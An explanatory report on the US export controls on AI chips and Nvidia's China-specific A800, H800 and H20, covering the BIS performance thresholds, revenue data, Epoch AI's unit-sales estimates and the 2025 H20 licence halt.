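# Nvidia's sales of export-compliant AI chips to China, 2022 to 2025

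## The US limits and the chips Nvidia built to meet them

The A800, H800 and H20 are AI chips that Nvidia designed for customers in China after the United States restricted exports of its best chips in 2022. Each is a weakened version of a chip sold elsewhere, and each met the export limits in force at its launch, so Nvidia could ship it without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, tightened the limits in October 2023, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. The H20 replaced them until April 2025, when the government began to require a licence for it as well. Nvidia has not published unit sales for any of the three, so the number that reached China can only be estimated.

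### What an AI chip does

A data-centre AI chip, or graphics processing unit (GPU), carries out a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. AI models consist mostly of large grids of numbers, and using a model means multiplying those grids together. Training builds a model from data by repeatedly adjusting the numbers. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question.

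Two speeds matter besides the rate of calculation. Interconnect bandwidth is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters most when thousands of chips share one training job. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip reads its own memory. Much of the H20's history follows from a difference between training and inference. Training is usually limited by the rate of calculation and inference by memory bandwidth, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank study of a later export decision.

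Sales figures for these chips follow Nvidia's fiscal years, which end in late January and are numbered by the year in which they end. Fiscal 2023, for example, ended on 29 January 2023 (Nvidia, 2023).

### The 2022 limits: two conditions at once

The first restriction came on 26 August 2022, when the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to export the A100, then its main AI chip, or the forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia (company statement quoted in Tom's Hardware, *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) identified this as an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rarely uses. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on a single company where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of military use. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $400 million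 in sales (McGregor, 2022, *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*).

According to the trade publication Converge Digest, the letter also required Nvidia to get a licence for any future chip that roughly equalled the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed. A chip that equalled it in only one of these did not need a licence.

BIS kept that structure when it issued a general rule on 7 October 2022, with the chip control taking effect on 21 October. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China only if it met both of these conditions:

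- a combined two-way transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more to and from other chips, not counting memory;
- a processing score of 4,800 or more.

The score, which BIS later named total processing performance (TPP), is a chip's trillions of operations per second times the length, in binary digits (bits), of the numbers it multiplies. A chip typically works about twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying by the length offsets the difference. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Exporters must use the manufacturer's highest advertised rate, but they leave out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data, which can double the advertised number.

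The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16), 4 percent over the threshold. Its links run at 600 GB/s, exactly at the threshold. BIS had in effect based the rule on the A100's specifications. The H100 far exceeded both thresholds, with a TPP of 15,832 and links of 900 GB/s.

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia had to bring it under just one of them. It reduced the link speed. The A800 is an A100 with links slowed to 400 GB/s, and the H800 is an H100 with links slowed to the same speed. Nvidia had to make this change permanent, because the rule also covered any chip that a user could program to reach 600 GB/s. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the silicon as basically identical to that of the restricted originals. The H800 is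 also much slower than the H100 on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulation needs and AI hardly uses.

The cut had little effect on a single chip but slowed large clusters somewhat, because chips constantly pass partial results to one another during training and must wait when the links are slow. Engineers can hide part of the delay by having chips calculate while data is in transit. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly used a few thousand H800s and offset their slower links with optimisations of this kind.

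### The 2023 limits: performance and density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to a similar view of the loophole. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that replaced the first set of limits, says BIS had learned of chips outside the 2022 control with "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The bureau's 17 October announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), removed interconnect bandwidth from the test, so slower links no longer helped a chip avoid the controls.

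With the link condition gone, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. BIS explained in the rule that this stops buyers from getting around the TPP limit by combining many small, efficient chips into something as powerful as a restricted chip.

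For data-centre chips bound for China, the thresholds work in two tiers. In the upper tier the exporter needs a licence, and BIS presumes that it will refuse. A chip belongs there if it has

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

In the lower tier the exporter must notify BIS, which decides within 25 days whether the shipment can go ahead or needs a licence after all. A chip falls into this tier if it has

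- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

The density threshold again appears to be based on the A100. That chip's die has an area of 826 square millimetres, which gives it a performance density of 6.04, just above the 5.92 at which the upper tier begins.

The A800 and H800 have the same TPP as the chips they derive from, so both now needed a licence. Nvidia (2023) listed them in a filing on the day of the announcement, along with the A100, the H100 and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The published rule took effect on 17 November 2023, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the requirement applied to its data-centre chips immediately. In February 2024 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said that the government had not granted the company a licence for restricted products (Fortune,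 2024).

### Working the H20 through the test

Nvidia responded within weeks with the H20 and two smaller chips for China. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), published by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis on 9 November 2023, gave details of the three chips and reported that Nvidia already had samples and would start mass production within a month. By the time Kress spoke in February, Nvidia had begun shipping products to China that needed no licence.

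The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second on about 814 square millimetres of silicon:

- TPP: 296 × 8 = 2,368, against a threshold of 2,400.
- Performance density: 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, against a threshold of 3.2.

The H20 therefore stays out of both tiers, and Nvidia did not have to notify BIS. The chip's TPP is just over 1 percent below the threshold and its density is about 9 percent below, so TPP was the tighter constraint. If the chip had reached a TPP of 2,400, the density threshold would have dropped from 3.2 to 1.6, and the H20 is well above that.

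The density measure also favours large chips over efficient ones. The H20 would have crossed the 3.2 threshold if it had delivered the same performance from a processor die smaller than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia avoided this by keeping the full-sized H100 die and disabling much of its circuitry, which worked because BIS counts the die's whole area, including disabled circuits.

The table compares the three export-compliant chips with the two they replaced. The operations figures are rated peaks at 8-bit precision, and all figures are for the versions Nvidia builds into its multi-chip servers. The last column shows when Nvidia could sell each chip to China without a licence.

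| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect bandwidth | Licence-free sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | 2020 to August 2022 |
| A800 | 624 | 4,992 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | November 2022 to October 2023 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | None |
| H800 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | March 2023 to October 2023 |
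| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Early 2024 to April 2025 |

The H800 was on sale for about seven months, the shortest time of the three. It was by far the most powerful AI chip that Nvidia could sell to China without a licence in these years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the TPP of the best Nvidia chip available in the United States with that of the best one exportable to China. The US chip's TPP is 23.6 times as high if the exportable chip is the H20, and 3.54 times as high if it is the H200, a later version of the H100 with the same processor and better memory. These figures imply that the H200 is about 6.7 times as powerful as the H20, which matches the ratio of their rated speeds, 1,979 to 296. IFP's estimate is a little lower, at almost six.

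### Slow at training, fast at inference

The H20 was a poor substitute for the H800 in training. Matching the peak calculation rate of one H800 takes nearly seven H20s, each needing its own space, power and cabling. The H20 is less than half as fast as even the A100, a chip from 2020. It regained the H100's full 900 GB/s links because BIS no longer counted link speed. The faster links make a large cluster of H20s easier to run efficiently, but they cannot make up for the chip's slower calculation.

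The H20 can be faster than the H100 at inference. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially the whole model from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make it up) at 8 bits each fills 70 GB. The H100 reads it in about 21 milliseconds and the H20 in about 17.5. The calculations for one token, roughly two operations per parameter, take the H100 less than 0.1 milliseconds and the H20 about 0.5. With a single user, both chips therefore spend nearly all their time reading memory, and the H20 is about 19 percent faster.

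The best-known claim about the H20 comes from Patel and colleagues, who wrote that one of the new China chips, which their title identifies as the H20, was "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference" (an LLM is a large language model). The figure is close to the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth, and a comparison with that result has to assume that memory limits speed. The H20's larger memory may explain the rest of the difference. In the example above, it leaves 26 GB free for the text of users' conversations, compared with 10 GB on the H100, so the chip can serve more people at once. The claim was made before mass production, so it cannot be based on use in customers' data centres.

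The H20's advantage shrinks as it serves more users at once. Operators normally serve many users together, because the chip can then produce a token for each of them with one reading of the model. Each extra user adds calculations but doesn't lengthen that reading. In the same simplified example, the H20 reaches the limit of its calculation speed at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 overtakes it beyond about 44. Long prompts also favour the H100, because a chip processes all the words of a prompt in parallel, which makes calculation speed the limit. Long conversations favour the H20, because the chip must reread each user's stored text for every new token. The H20 is therefore faster than the H100 for some kinds of inference, but slower for others and for training.

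Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 BIS test limited memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo and colleagues note the omission and point out how much memory matters for AI. In 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast type that these chips use, when sold separately but not when packaged with a processor. The H20's memory bandwidth, its main strength, therefore remained outside the published thresholds. Nvidia could sell the chip without a licence until the government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 itself, which Nvidia disclosed in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025).

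## China revenue and the number of chips sold

Nvidia publishes its revenue by country and by type of product but doesn't combine the two, so its filings don't show how much of its China revenue came from AI chips. Outsiders therefore estimate how many A800s, H800s and H20s it sold by attributing part of the revenue to one chip and dividing by that chip's price. The price is also an outside estimate, as is the chip's share of the revenue in nearly every quarter.

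### Two measures of China revenue

Nvidia has assigned sales to countries in two ways. The billing basis uses the country where the customer receives the invoice, and the headquarters basis uses the country where the direct customer has its head office. Direct customers buy from Nvidia itself and are often server makers or distributors that resell to the final user.

According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the company switched to the headquarters basis in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 because it thinks this better shows where its revenue comes from. It also recalculated the two previous years. The billing figures below come from Nvidia's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) and, for fiscal 2025, its annual filing signed in February 2025. Figures for China include Hong Kong throughout.

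| Fiscal year | Total revenue | China, billing basis | Share of total | China, headquarters basis | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $26.9bn | $7.1bn | 26% | Not published | |
| 2023 | $27.0bn | $5.8bn | 21% | Not published | |
| 2024 | $60.9bn | $10.3bn | 17% | $12.3bn | 20% |
| 2025 | $130.5bn | $17.1bn | 13% | $25.0bn | 19% |
| 2026 | $215.9bn | Not in annual report | | $19.7bn | 9% |

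China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell every year on either basis, but sales to China did not always fall. Nvidia's revenue billed to China more than doubled between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025, while its total revenue grew almost fivefold.

Nvidia's China revenue for fiscal 2025 differs by $7.9 billion depending on whether it is counted by billing location or by customer headquarters, probably in large part because of invoicing through Singapore. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion there that year, 18 percent of its revenue, although shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent. Nvidia says customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing. Sales to a Chinese company that does this count towards Singapore by billing location but towards China by headquarters.

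In the fiscal 2025 tables, counting revenue by customers' headquarters instead of billing location lowers the combined total for Singapore and other countries by about $27 billion. It raises the totals for the United States by $16.2 billion, China by $7.9 billion and Taiwan by $3.0 billion. Companies headquartered in China must therefore have been invoiced for at least $7.9 billion outside the country.

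Neither basis shows where the chips are used. For example, Nvidia estimates that 76 percent of its fiscal 2026 data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Similarly, a Chinese server maker may sell its servers abroad, and a Chinese internet company may buy through a Taiwanese company.

Both measures also cover everything Nvidia sells, including gaming cards and the networking equipment that links chips together. This matters most in the early years, because gaming's share of Nvidia's worldwide revenue fell from 46 percent in fiscal 2022 to 9 percent in fiscal 2025. China revenue fell by 19 percent in fiscal 2023, but worldwide gaming revenue fell by 27 percent that year, and the first chip controls applied for only the last five months. The drop in China revenue therefore doesn't measure how much revenue Nvidia lost because of the controls.

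### Where the fiscal 2026 revenue came from

Fiscal 2026 is the only year in which H20 revenue can be compared directly with China revenue. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, during which the chip began to require an export licence. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, part of the fiscal 2026 filing, reports about $60 million more from H20s sold under licences that the US government granted in August 2025. The total is less than $4.7 billion, or about 24 percent of the $19.7 billion that Nvidia attributes to China. The remaining $15.0 billion or so came from other products.

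According to the filing, Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue under its licence to sell the more powerful H200 to China. It breaks down revenue by product only worldwide: $162.4 billion from compute (AI chips and the systems built around them), $31.4 billion from networking, $16.0 billion from gaming and about $6.2 billion from everything else.

Gaming cards are unlikely to account for the whole $15.0 billion gap. Nvidia's worldwide sales outside data centres were $22.2 billion, and customers headquartered in China would have had to buy 68 percent of that. If they bought a third, the remaining gap of about $7.6 billion could only be data-centre equipment other than the H20.

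Such equipment may not have gone to China. Nvidia warns that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the headquarters location, and Chinese companies use data centres abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count the country's AI chips, includes projects by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. The filing doesn't break down the $15.0 billion by product or location, so it can't show how many chips entered China. It is also not evidence that any sale broke the rules.

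### Epoch AI's sales model

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI chip sales. Its method for Nvidia comes down to one formula:

units sold = (compute revenue × the chip's share of compute revenue) ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia reports compute revenue every quarter but doesn't consistently break it down by chip, so Epoch AI infers each chip's share mostly from what the company tells investors about its sales. Epoch AI takes chip prices from press reports and analysts.

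For the H20, Epoch AI uses a share of about 13 percent from February 2024 to April 2025. Its average price is the geometric mean of a low and a high figure (the square root of one multiplied by the other), which gives about $12,200 for 2024 and $11,400 for 2025. The calculation has two parts:

- Fiscal 2025: 13 percent of $102.2 billion is $13.3 billion. Divided by $12,200, that is 1.09 million chips.
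- The first quarter of fiscal 2026: Nvidia's own figure of $4.6 billion, divided by $11,400, is 0.40 million chips.

The total is 1.49 million chips. Only the second part, just over a quarter of the total, is based on H20 revenue that Nvidia disclosed.

The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI's range is $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025. Using the top of both ranges lowers the total to 1.24 million chips, while using the bottom raises it to 1.79 million. The evidence for these ranges is thin but fairly consistent. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report of $12,000 to $15,000 per card in February 2024 and a report of $12,000 from the hardware site TechPowerUp that July.

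The older chips have even fewer reported prices. The Financial Times reported a price of about $10,000 for the A800 in 2023, and Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000, the same as for the A100. Reuters reported that servers with eight H800s sold for 2 million yuan (about $280,000), or about $35,000 per chip including the rest of the server. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $35,000 for the H800 and excludes street prices of up to $69,000 as unrepresentative.

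A reported price may also differ from what Nvidia earned per chip. If it includes a reseller's margin, Nvidia earned less per chip and must have sold more chips than the formula gives. The formula gives too many chips when Nvidia sells whole servers, because compute revenue then includes other parts. Epoch AI chose price ranges wide enough to allow for this. Compute revenue also includes software and cloud services, which Epoch AI estimates make up 1 to 5 percent of it.

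Epoch AI's overall model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In late 2025 he put sales outside China at 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell. The model's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These errors of about 8 and 15 percent are small for a method of this kind, but Huang's figures exclude China, so they can't be used to check the share or the price that Epoch AI assumes for the H20.

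### The H20's share of revenue

The 13 percent share is the weakest part of Epoch AI's estimate. It matches China's share of Nvidia's total revenue in fiscal 2025 by billing location, but Epoch AI applies it to compute revenue alone. This is valid only if China also accounted for 13 percent of compute revenue and nearly all of that revenue came from H20s.

China's share of Nvidia's total revenue may overstate its share of data-centre revenue, because the total includes gaming. If China took 26 percent of Nvidia's sales outside data centres in fiscal 2025, the same as its share of total revenue before the controls, those sales would account for $4.0 billion of the $17.1 billion in China revenue. The remaining $13.1 billion would be 11.3 percent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre revenue. Applying that share to compute revenue lowers the fiscal 2025 estimate from 1.09 million H20s to about 950,000.

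The choice of basis matters more and works in the other direction. On the headquarters basis, China's share was 19.2 percent, which would give 1.61 million H20s in fiscal 2025 alone. That is probably too many, because the headquarters figure includes purchases by Chinese companies for data centres abroad, where they had no need to choose a weakened chip. But the billing figure must exclude any H20s that Chinese buyers paid for through Singapore, and no disclosure shows how many there were.

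Nvidia's figure for the quarter to April 2025 offers some support for 13 percent. The $4.6 billion of H20 sales was 11.8 percent of data-centre revenue and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about 13 percent of compute revenue. But the quarter was unusual, because the licence requirement arrived 18 days before it ended and cut sales short, and because buyers who expected a ban had reason to order early.

A constant share is also doubtful at the start of the period. By February 2024, after the A800 and H800 became unavailable, China's share of data-centre revenue had dropped to a mid-single-digit percentage (Lim, 2024, *Nvidia's China sales are down to a 'mid-single-digit percentage'*), so H20 sales had to grow from a low base. The analyst Claus Aasholm, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's defeatured H20 GPUs sell surprisingly well in China*, estimated that they grew by 50 percent every quarter. In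 Epoch AI's figures, they grew by 23 percent in the third quarter of 2024 and 19 percent in the fourth. If sales had grown at Aasholm's rate and reached Epoch AI's fourth-quarter figure, the 2024 total would be about 780,000 chips, almost a fifth below Epoch AI's total.

The A800 and H800 estimates avoid part of this problem because Epoch AI had a figure of 19 percent for China's share of data-centre revenue in the relevant period. Nvidia did not disclose how that revenue was split between the two chips. An H800 cost more than twice as much as an A800, so the split has a large effect on the estimated number of chips sold. Moving $1 billion of revenue from the H800 to the A800 would remove about 34,000 H800s and add about 82,000 A800s.

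### The estimates and their ranges

The central figures below are sums of the quarterly estimates Epoch AI published in January 2026, as reported by ChinaTalk. The ranges for the A800 and H800 are sums of the low and high ends of each quarter's 90 percent interval. For the H20, the quarterly intervals for 2024 add up to a range of 743,000 to 1.25 million chips, with a central estimate of 963,000. The table's H20 range uses the same ratios of low and high ends to the central estimate for the whole sales period.

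| Chip | Price range used | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | $10,000 to $15,000 | 121,000 | 93,000 to 158,000 |
| H800 | $25,000 to $35,000 | 116,000 | 94,000 to 144,000 |
| H20 | $10,000 to $15,000 (2024), $10,000 to $13,000 (2025) | 1.5 million | 1.2 to 1.9 million |

Adding the ends of the quarterly ranges assumes that an estimate that is too low in one quarter is too low in all of them. This is reasonable for price errors, which would carry over from quarter to quarter, but it makes the resulting ranges somewhat wide if other errors cancel out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cautions against treating the database's unrounded figures as precise.

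The intervals are also too narrow to cover the difference between counts based on billing revenue and counts based on headquarters revenue. For 2024, the upper end is 30 percent above the central estimate, but using the headquarters share would raise the count by 48 percent. The range in the table is best read as the uncertainty that remains if the billing share is roughly right.

At Epoch AI's average prices, the A800s and H800s together were worth about $4.9 billion. Nvidia billed more than twice that amount to China in fiscal 2024 alone, which also suggests that much of its China revenue came from other products.

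Epoch AI assumes that every export-compliant chip went to a customer in China, although it notes that Nvidia sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside the country. At $11,400 each, that is about 44,000 chips, or about 3 percent of the total.

### Other estimates for 2024

Several published figures put H20 sales in 2024 at around a million, but they are not all independent. In July 2024 SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would sell more than a million H20s in China that year, worth about $12 billion. In February 2025 Reuters reported that unnamed analysts estimated shipments of about 1 million units and revenue of over $12 billion. These numbers are so close to the forecast that the later report may repeat it. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* refers to estimates of roughly one million legal deliveries of Nvidia chips in 2024 but does not add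 its own count.

Epoch AI's estimate of 963,000 chips for the calendar year is partly independent of these figures. It takes revenue from Nvidia's accounts, but it takes prices from the same press and analyst reports and cites the Reuters estimate as part of its evidence. The agreement in dollars is therefore more informative. Epoch AI's model gives about $11.8 billion, and SemiAnalysis forecast $12 billion. ChinaTalk's totals come from Epoch AI, so they add no further confirmation.

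The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that the research firm Omdia estimated ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Tencent had each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips that year, including H20s. Together that is 460,000, a little under half of Epoch AI's figure for the whole country. That share is plausible for two of China's largest internet companies, but the comparison is only a rough check on Epoch AI's figure, since the orders may include other chips and some may have arrived after the year ended.

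Omdia's figures for individual companies can also be very inaccurate. It estimated that Meta bought 224,000 Hopper chips in 2024, but Meta had said in January that it planned to buy 340,000. Meta never confirmed whether it did.

The market research firm IDC gives the count that fits worst. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* cites IDC's estimate, first reported by Reuters, that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards in China, 55 percent of the market. That is more than Epoch AI's total of 1.7 million for the A800, H800 and H20 over their whole time on sale.

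IDC probably counts a wider range of products than Epoch AI. Its figure for AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, is 160,000 units, while ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, puts Chinese purchases of AMD's equivalent of the H20 at 32,500. Epoch AI counts only the leading AI chips and leaves out Nvidia's lower-grade data-centre cards, which could account for much of the gap in the Nvidia figures. Without a breakdown by model, IDC's figure can't be used to check the estimate of 1.5 million H20s.

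## Advance buying, the 2025 H20 halt and what followed

Sales of the export-compliant chips depended partly on when Chinese companies expected the next restriction. An export control stops new shipments but lets buyers keep the chips they already have. A company that expects a ban therefore has reason to buy the chips it will need next year now, even though it pays early and the hardware ages. These purchases raise sales before a ban and lower them afterwards, so comparing the two periods exaggerates how much demand the ban cut off.

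Advance orders may never be delivered. Nvidia says its manufacturing lead times have sometimes exceeded twelve months. Before the chips ship, customers may cancel or postpone their orders, or the government may change the rules. Press reports about these chips often give order values, which can't be added to the sales estimates in the previous section.

### The orders of 2023

The best-known example dates from August 2023, when the A800 and H800 were still on sale. The Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s for $1 billion, for delivery that year. They had also bought a further $4 billion of Nvidia chips for delivery in 2024, according to two people close to Nvidia. Qian (2023) quoted both figures in *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, a report for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, and asked Nvidia about them.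 Nvidia neither confirmed nor disputed the amounts, but replied that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre equipment and often order many months ahead.

The 2023 order works out at $10,000 per A800. The account gives no model or quantity for the 2024 order, and the number of chips depends heavily on the mix. At the prices in the previous section ($10,000 per A800 and $30,000 per H800), $4 billion would buy 400,000 A800s or about 133,000 H800s.

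Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $4.3 billion in the first quarter of that fiscal year, and China usually accounted for 20 to 25 percent of it, or roughly $1 billion a quarter. At that early 2023 pace, the four companies had ordered about five quarters' worth of chips.

Experts told Yicai that fear of tougher US restrictions was one reason for the rush to order chips. Another was scarcity. A developer of language models expected supplies to stay tight for one to two years. Either concern would lead a company to order early, so the size of the orders doesn't show how much of the buying was stockpiling.

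The experts also said that new export controls generally don't affect confirmed orders, which proved wrong within three months. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) summarised a Wall Street Journal report on the orders. When the government announced the October 2023 rule, Nvidia had already completed its Chinese orders for 2023, and it tried to deliver some of the 2024 orders before the rule took effect in mid-November. The government then applied the rule to Nvidia's data-centre chips immediately, so Nvidia lost more than three weeks in which to make those deliveries.

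The Journal put 2024 orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and other Chinese companies at more than $5 billion, while the Financial Times put them at $4 billion. The figures may differ because customers ordered more between August and October or because the newspapers counted different companies. Nvidia could no longer fill these orders with A800s or H800s. Some buyers may have switched to the H20 when it arrived in early 2024.

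Losing the orders cost Nvidia little at first, because customers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could make. In November 2023, the company expected sales to China and the other restricted destinations, about a quarter of its data-centre revenue, to "decline significantly" in the following quarter, but expected growth in other regions to more than offset this (Fortune, 2023).

Chinese companies that had already received their chips were better placed than those still waiting. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call on 15 November 2023 that the company had one of the largest stocks of AI chips in China. He said Tencent had been the first to order the H800 and had enough chips to develop at least a couple more generations of its Hunyuan language model. Lau had an interest in reassuring investors, but his account shows how a stockpile can delay the effect of a ban by a year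 or more.

### The H20 orders of early 2025

Demand for the H20 rose sharply at the start of 2025. In February, Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were increasing their orders because DeepSeek's low-cost AI models had become popular (cited in Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). On 2 April, the technology news site The Information reported that Chinese companies had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of the year.

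Nvidia's own figures make an order book of that size plausible. Nvidia (2025) reported that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, was unable to ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8.0 billion of H20 revenue in the next quarter, for a total of about $15.1 billion.

Without the halt, H20 sales would have reached $7.1 billion in the quarter to April, more than twice the quarterly average of about $3.3 billion that Epoch AI's model implies for the previous fiscal year. Nvidia would have shipped the remaining $2.5 billion of that in the last 18 days of the quarter, at more than double the daily rate up to then.

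This acceleration is consistent with buyers hurrying to beat a ban, but also with Reuters' explanation that DeepSeek increased demand. DeepSeek released its models for anyone to run, and the H20 is best at running finished models. The evidence for a surge in orders is therefore much stronger than the evidence that fear of a ban caused it.

### The halt of April 2025

The US government stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025 by requiring a licence for exports. It informed Nvidia of the requirement on 9 April and added on 14 April that the requirement would remain in force indefinitely. Nvidia made both messages public on 15 April in a stock-exchange filing, *Form 8-K* (2025).

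The requirement covered Hong Kong, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, as well as companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in any of these places. A Chinese company therefore couldn't avoid it by having H20s delivered to a data centre in another country.

The 2025 restriction applied to the H20 and to any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. These were the H20's main strengths, and the published thresholds of October 2023 limited neither. Nvidia had responded to earlier rules by reducing the specifications the government measured, but a chip with slower memory would have lost most of its appeal for inference. "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply," Jensen Huang said in May, according to The Decoder. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20.

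The government said it acted because the chips might be used in a supercomputer in China or diverted to one. The United States had restricted chips for use in such machines since 2022, regardless of the chips' individual performance. The H20's fast links make it suitable for supercomputers even though each chip calculates slowly.

On the day of Nvidia's filing, the think tank IFP argued that Chinese companies were probably already building supercomputers with H20s. Nellis and Freifeld quote its claim that Tencent was already training a large model at a site equipped with H20s, which IFP thought very probably broke the supercomputer controls. IFP was campaigning for restrictions on the H20. The Commerce Department named no company when it confirmed the new requirement, which also covered AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308.

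Nvidia first warned that the halt could cost it up to about $5.5 billion in charges for inventory, commitments to suppliers and related reserves. The actual charge was $4.5 billion. Colette Kress, the finance chief, told analysts that it was lower because the company could reuse some materials.

The charge covers chips and components that Nvidia had made or promised to buy, while the $2.5 billion and $8.0 billion are sales it expected to miss. Adding the charge to those figures would count some chips twice, once at cost and once at their selling price. The charge alone cut Nvidia's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from 71.3 to 61.0 percent for the quarter.

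The losses were much heavier than in 2023 because Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China, and customers elsewhere could buy faster chips. Long lead times added to the problem. Nvidia says it bases its commitments to suppliers on forecasts of demand and sometimes places component orders it can't cancel, so a surge in Chinese orders gave it reason to commit to more H20 parts just before the government stopped the exports.

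In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold some of the H20 stock that Huang had described in May as impossible to sell or repurpose. A customer outside China that the controls did not cover bought about $650 million of the chips, according to the earnings-call transcript published by AlphaStreet. Epoch AI gives a lower figure of $500 million for sales outside China.

### Why the reversal restored little trade

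In July 2025, three months after the halt, the Trump administration assured Nvidia that it could resume H20 shipments, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The licence requirement remained, but the government now intended to grant licences, and in August it issued the first ones for certain Chinese customers.

Nvidia still had not resumed sales to China when it reported its results at the end of August, according to Asianet Newsable. It left the H20 out of its revenue forecast for the next quarter, though Kress said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of the chips if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. Revenue under the August licences eventually came to about $60 million, or about 3 percent of the low end of that range.

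On the earnings call covered by Fortune (2025), Kress said the US administration wanted 15 percent of the proceeds from licensed sales but had not put the demand into a regulation by late August. Uncertainty over the payment is unlikely to have been the main obstacle, because Kress made the $2 billion to $5 billion conditional on geopolitics, not on the payment.

The greater difficulty came from China. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden features that would let outsiders track or disable it. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features. On 12 August Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work.

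These warnings were not a published ban, but large Chinese companies had strong reasons to follow them. Kress said in November 2025 that sizeable orders had never materialised, and blamed both geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Her explanation does not separate the effect of official pressure from that of buyers preferring other chips. The speed of the change suggests official pressure, since Chinese companies had ordered billions of dollars' worth of H20s only a few months before.

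The table converts the main H20 dollar figures into chip counts using Epoch AI's average 2025 price of $11,400 per chip, so any error in that price carries over to the counts. The first row's figure comes from a press report, and the others come from Nvidia.

| H20 figure | Value | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reported Chinese orders, January to March 2025 | At least $16bn | 1.4 million |
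| Sold in the quarter to April 2025, before the halt | $4.6bn | 404,000 |
| Not shipped in the same quarter | $2.5bn | 219,000 |
| Expected loss in the quarter to July 2025 | $8.0bn | 702,000 |
| Sold outside China in the quarter to July 2025 | $0.65bn | 57,000 |
| Sold to China under the August 2025 licences | $0.06bn | 5,000 |

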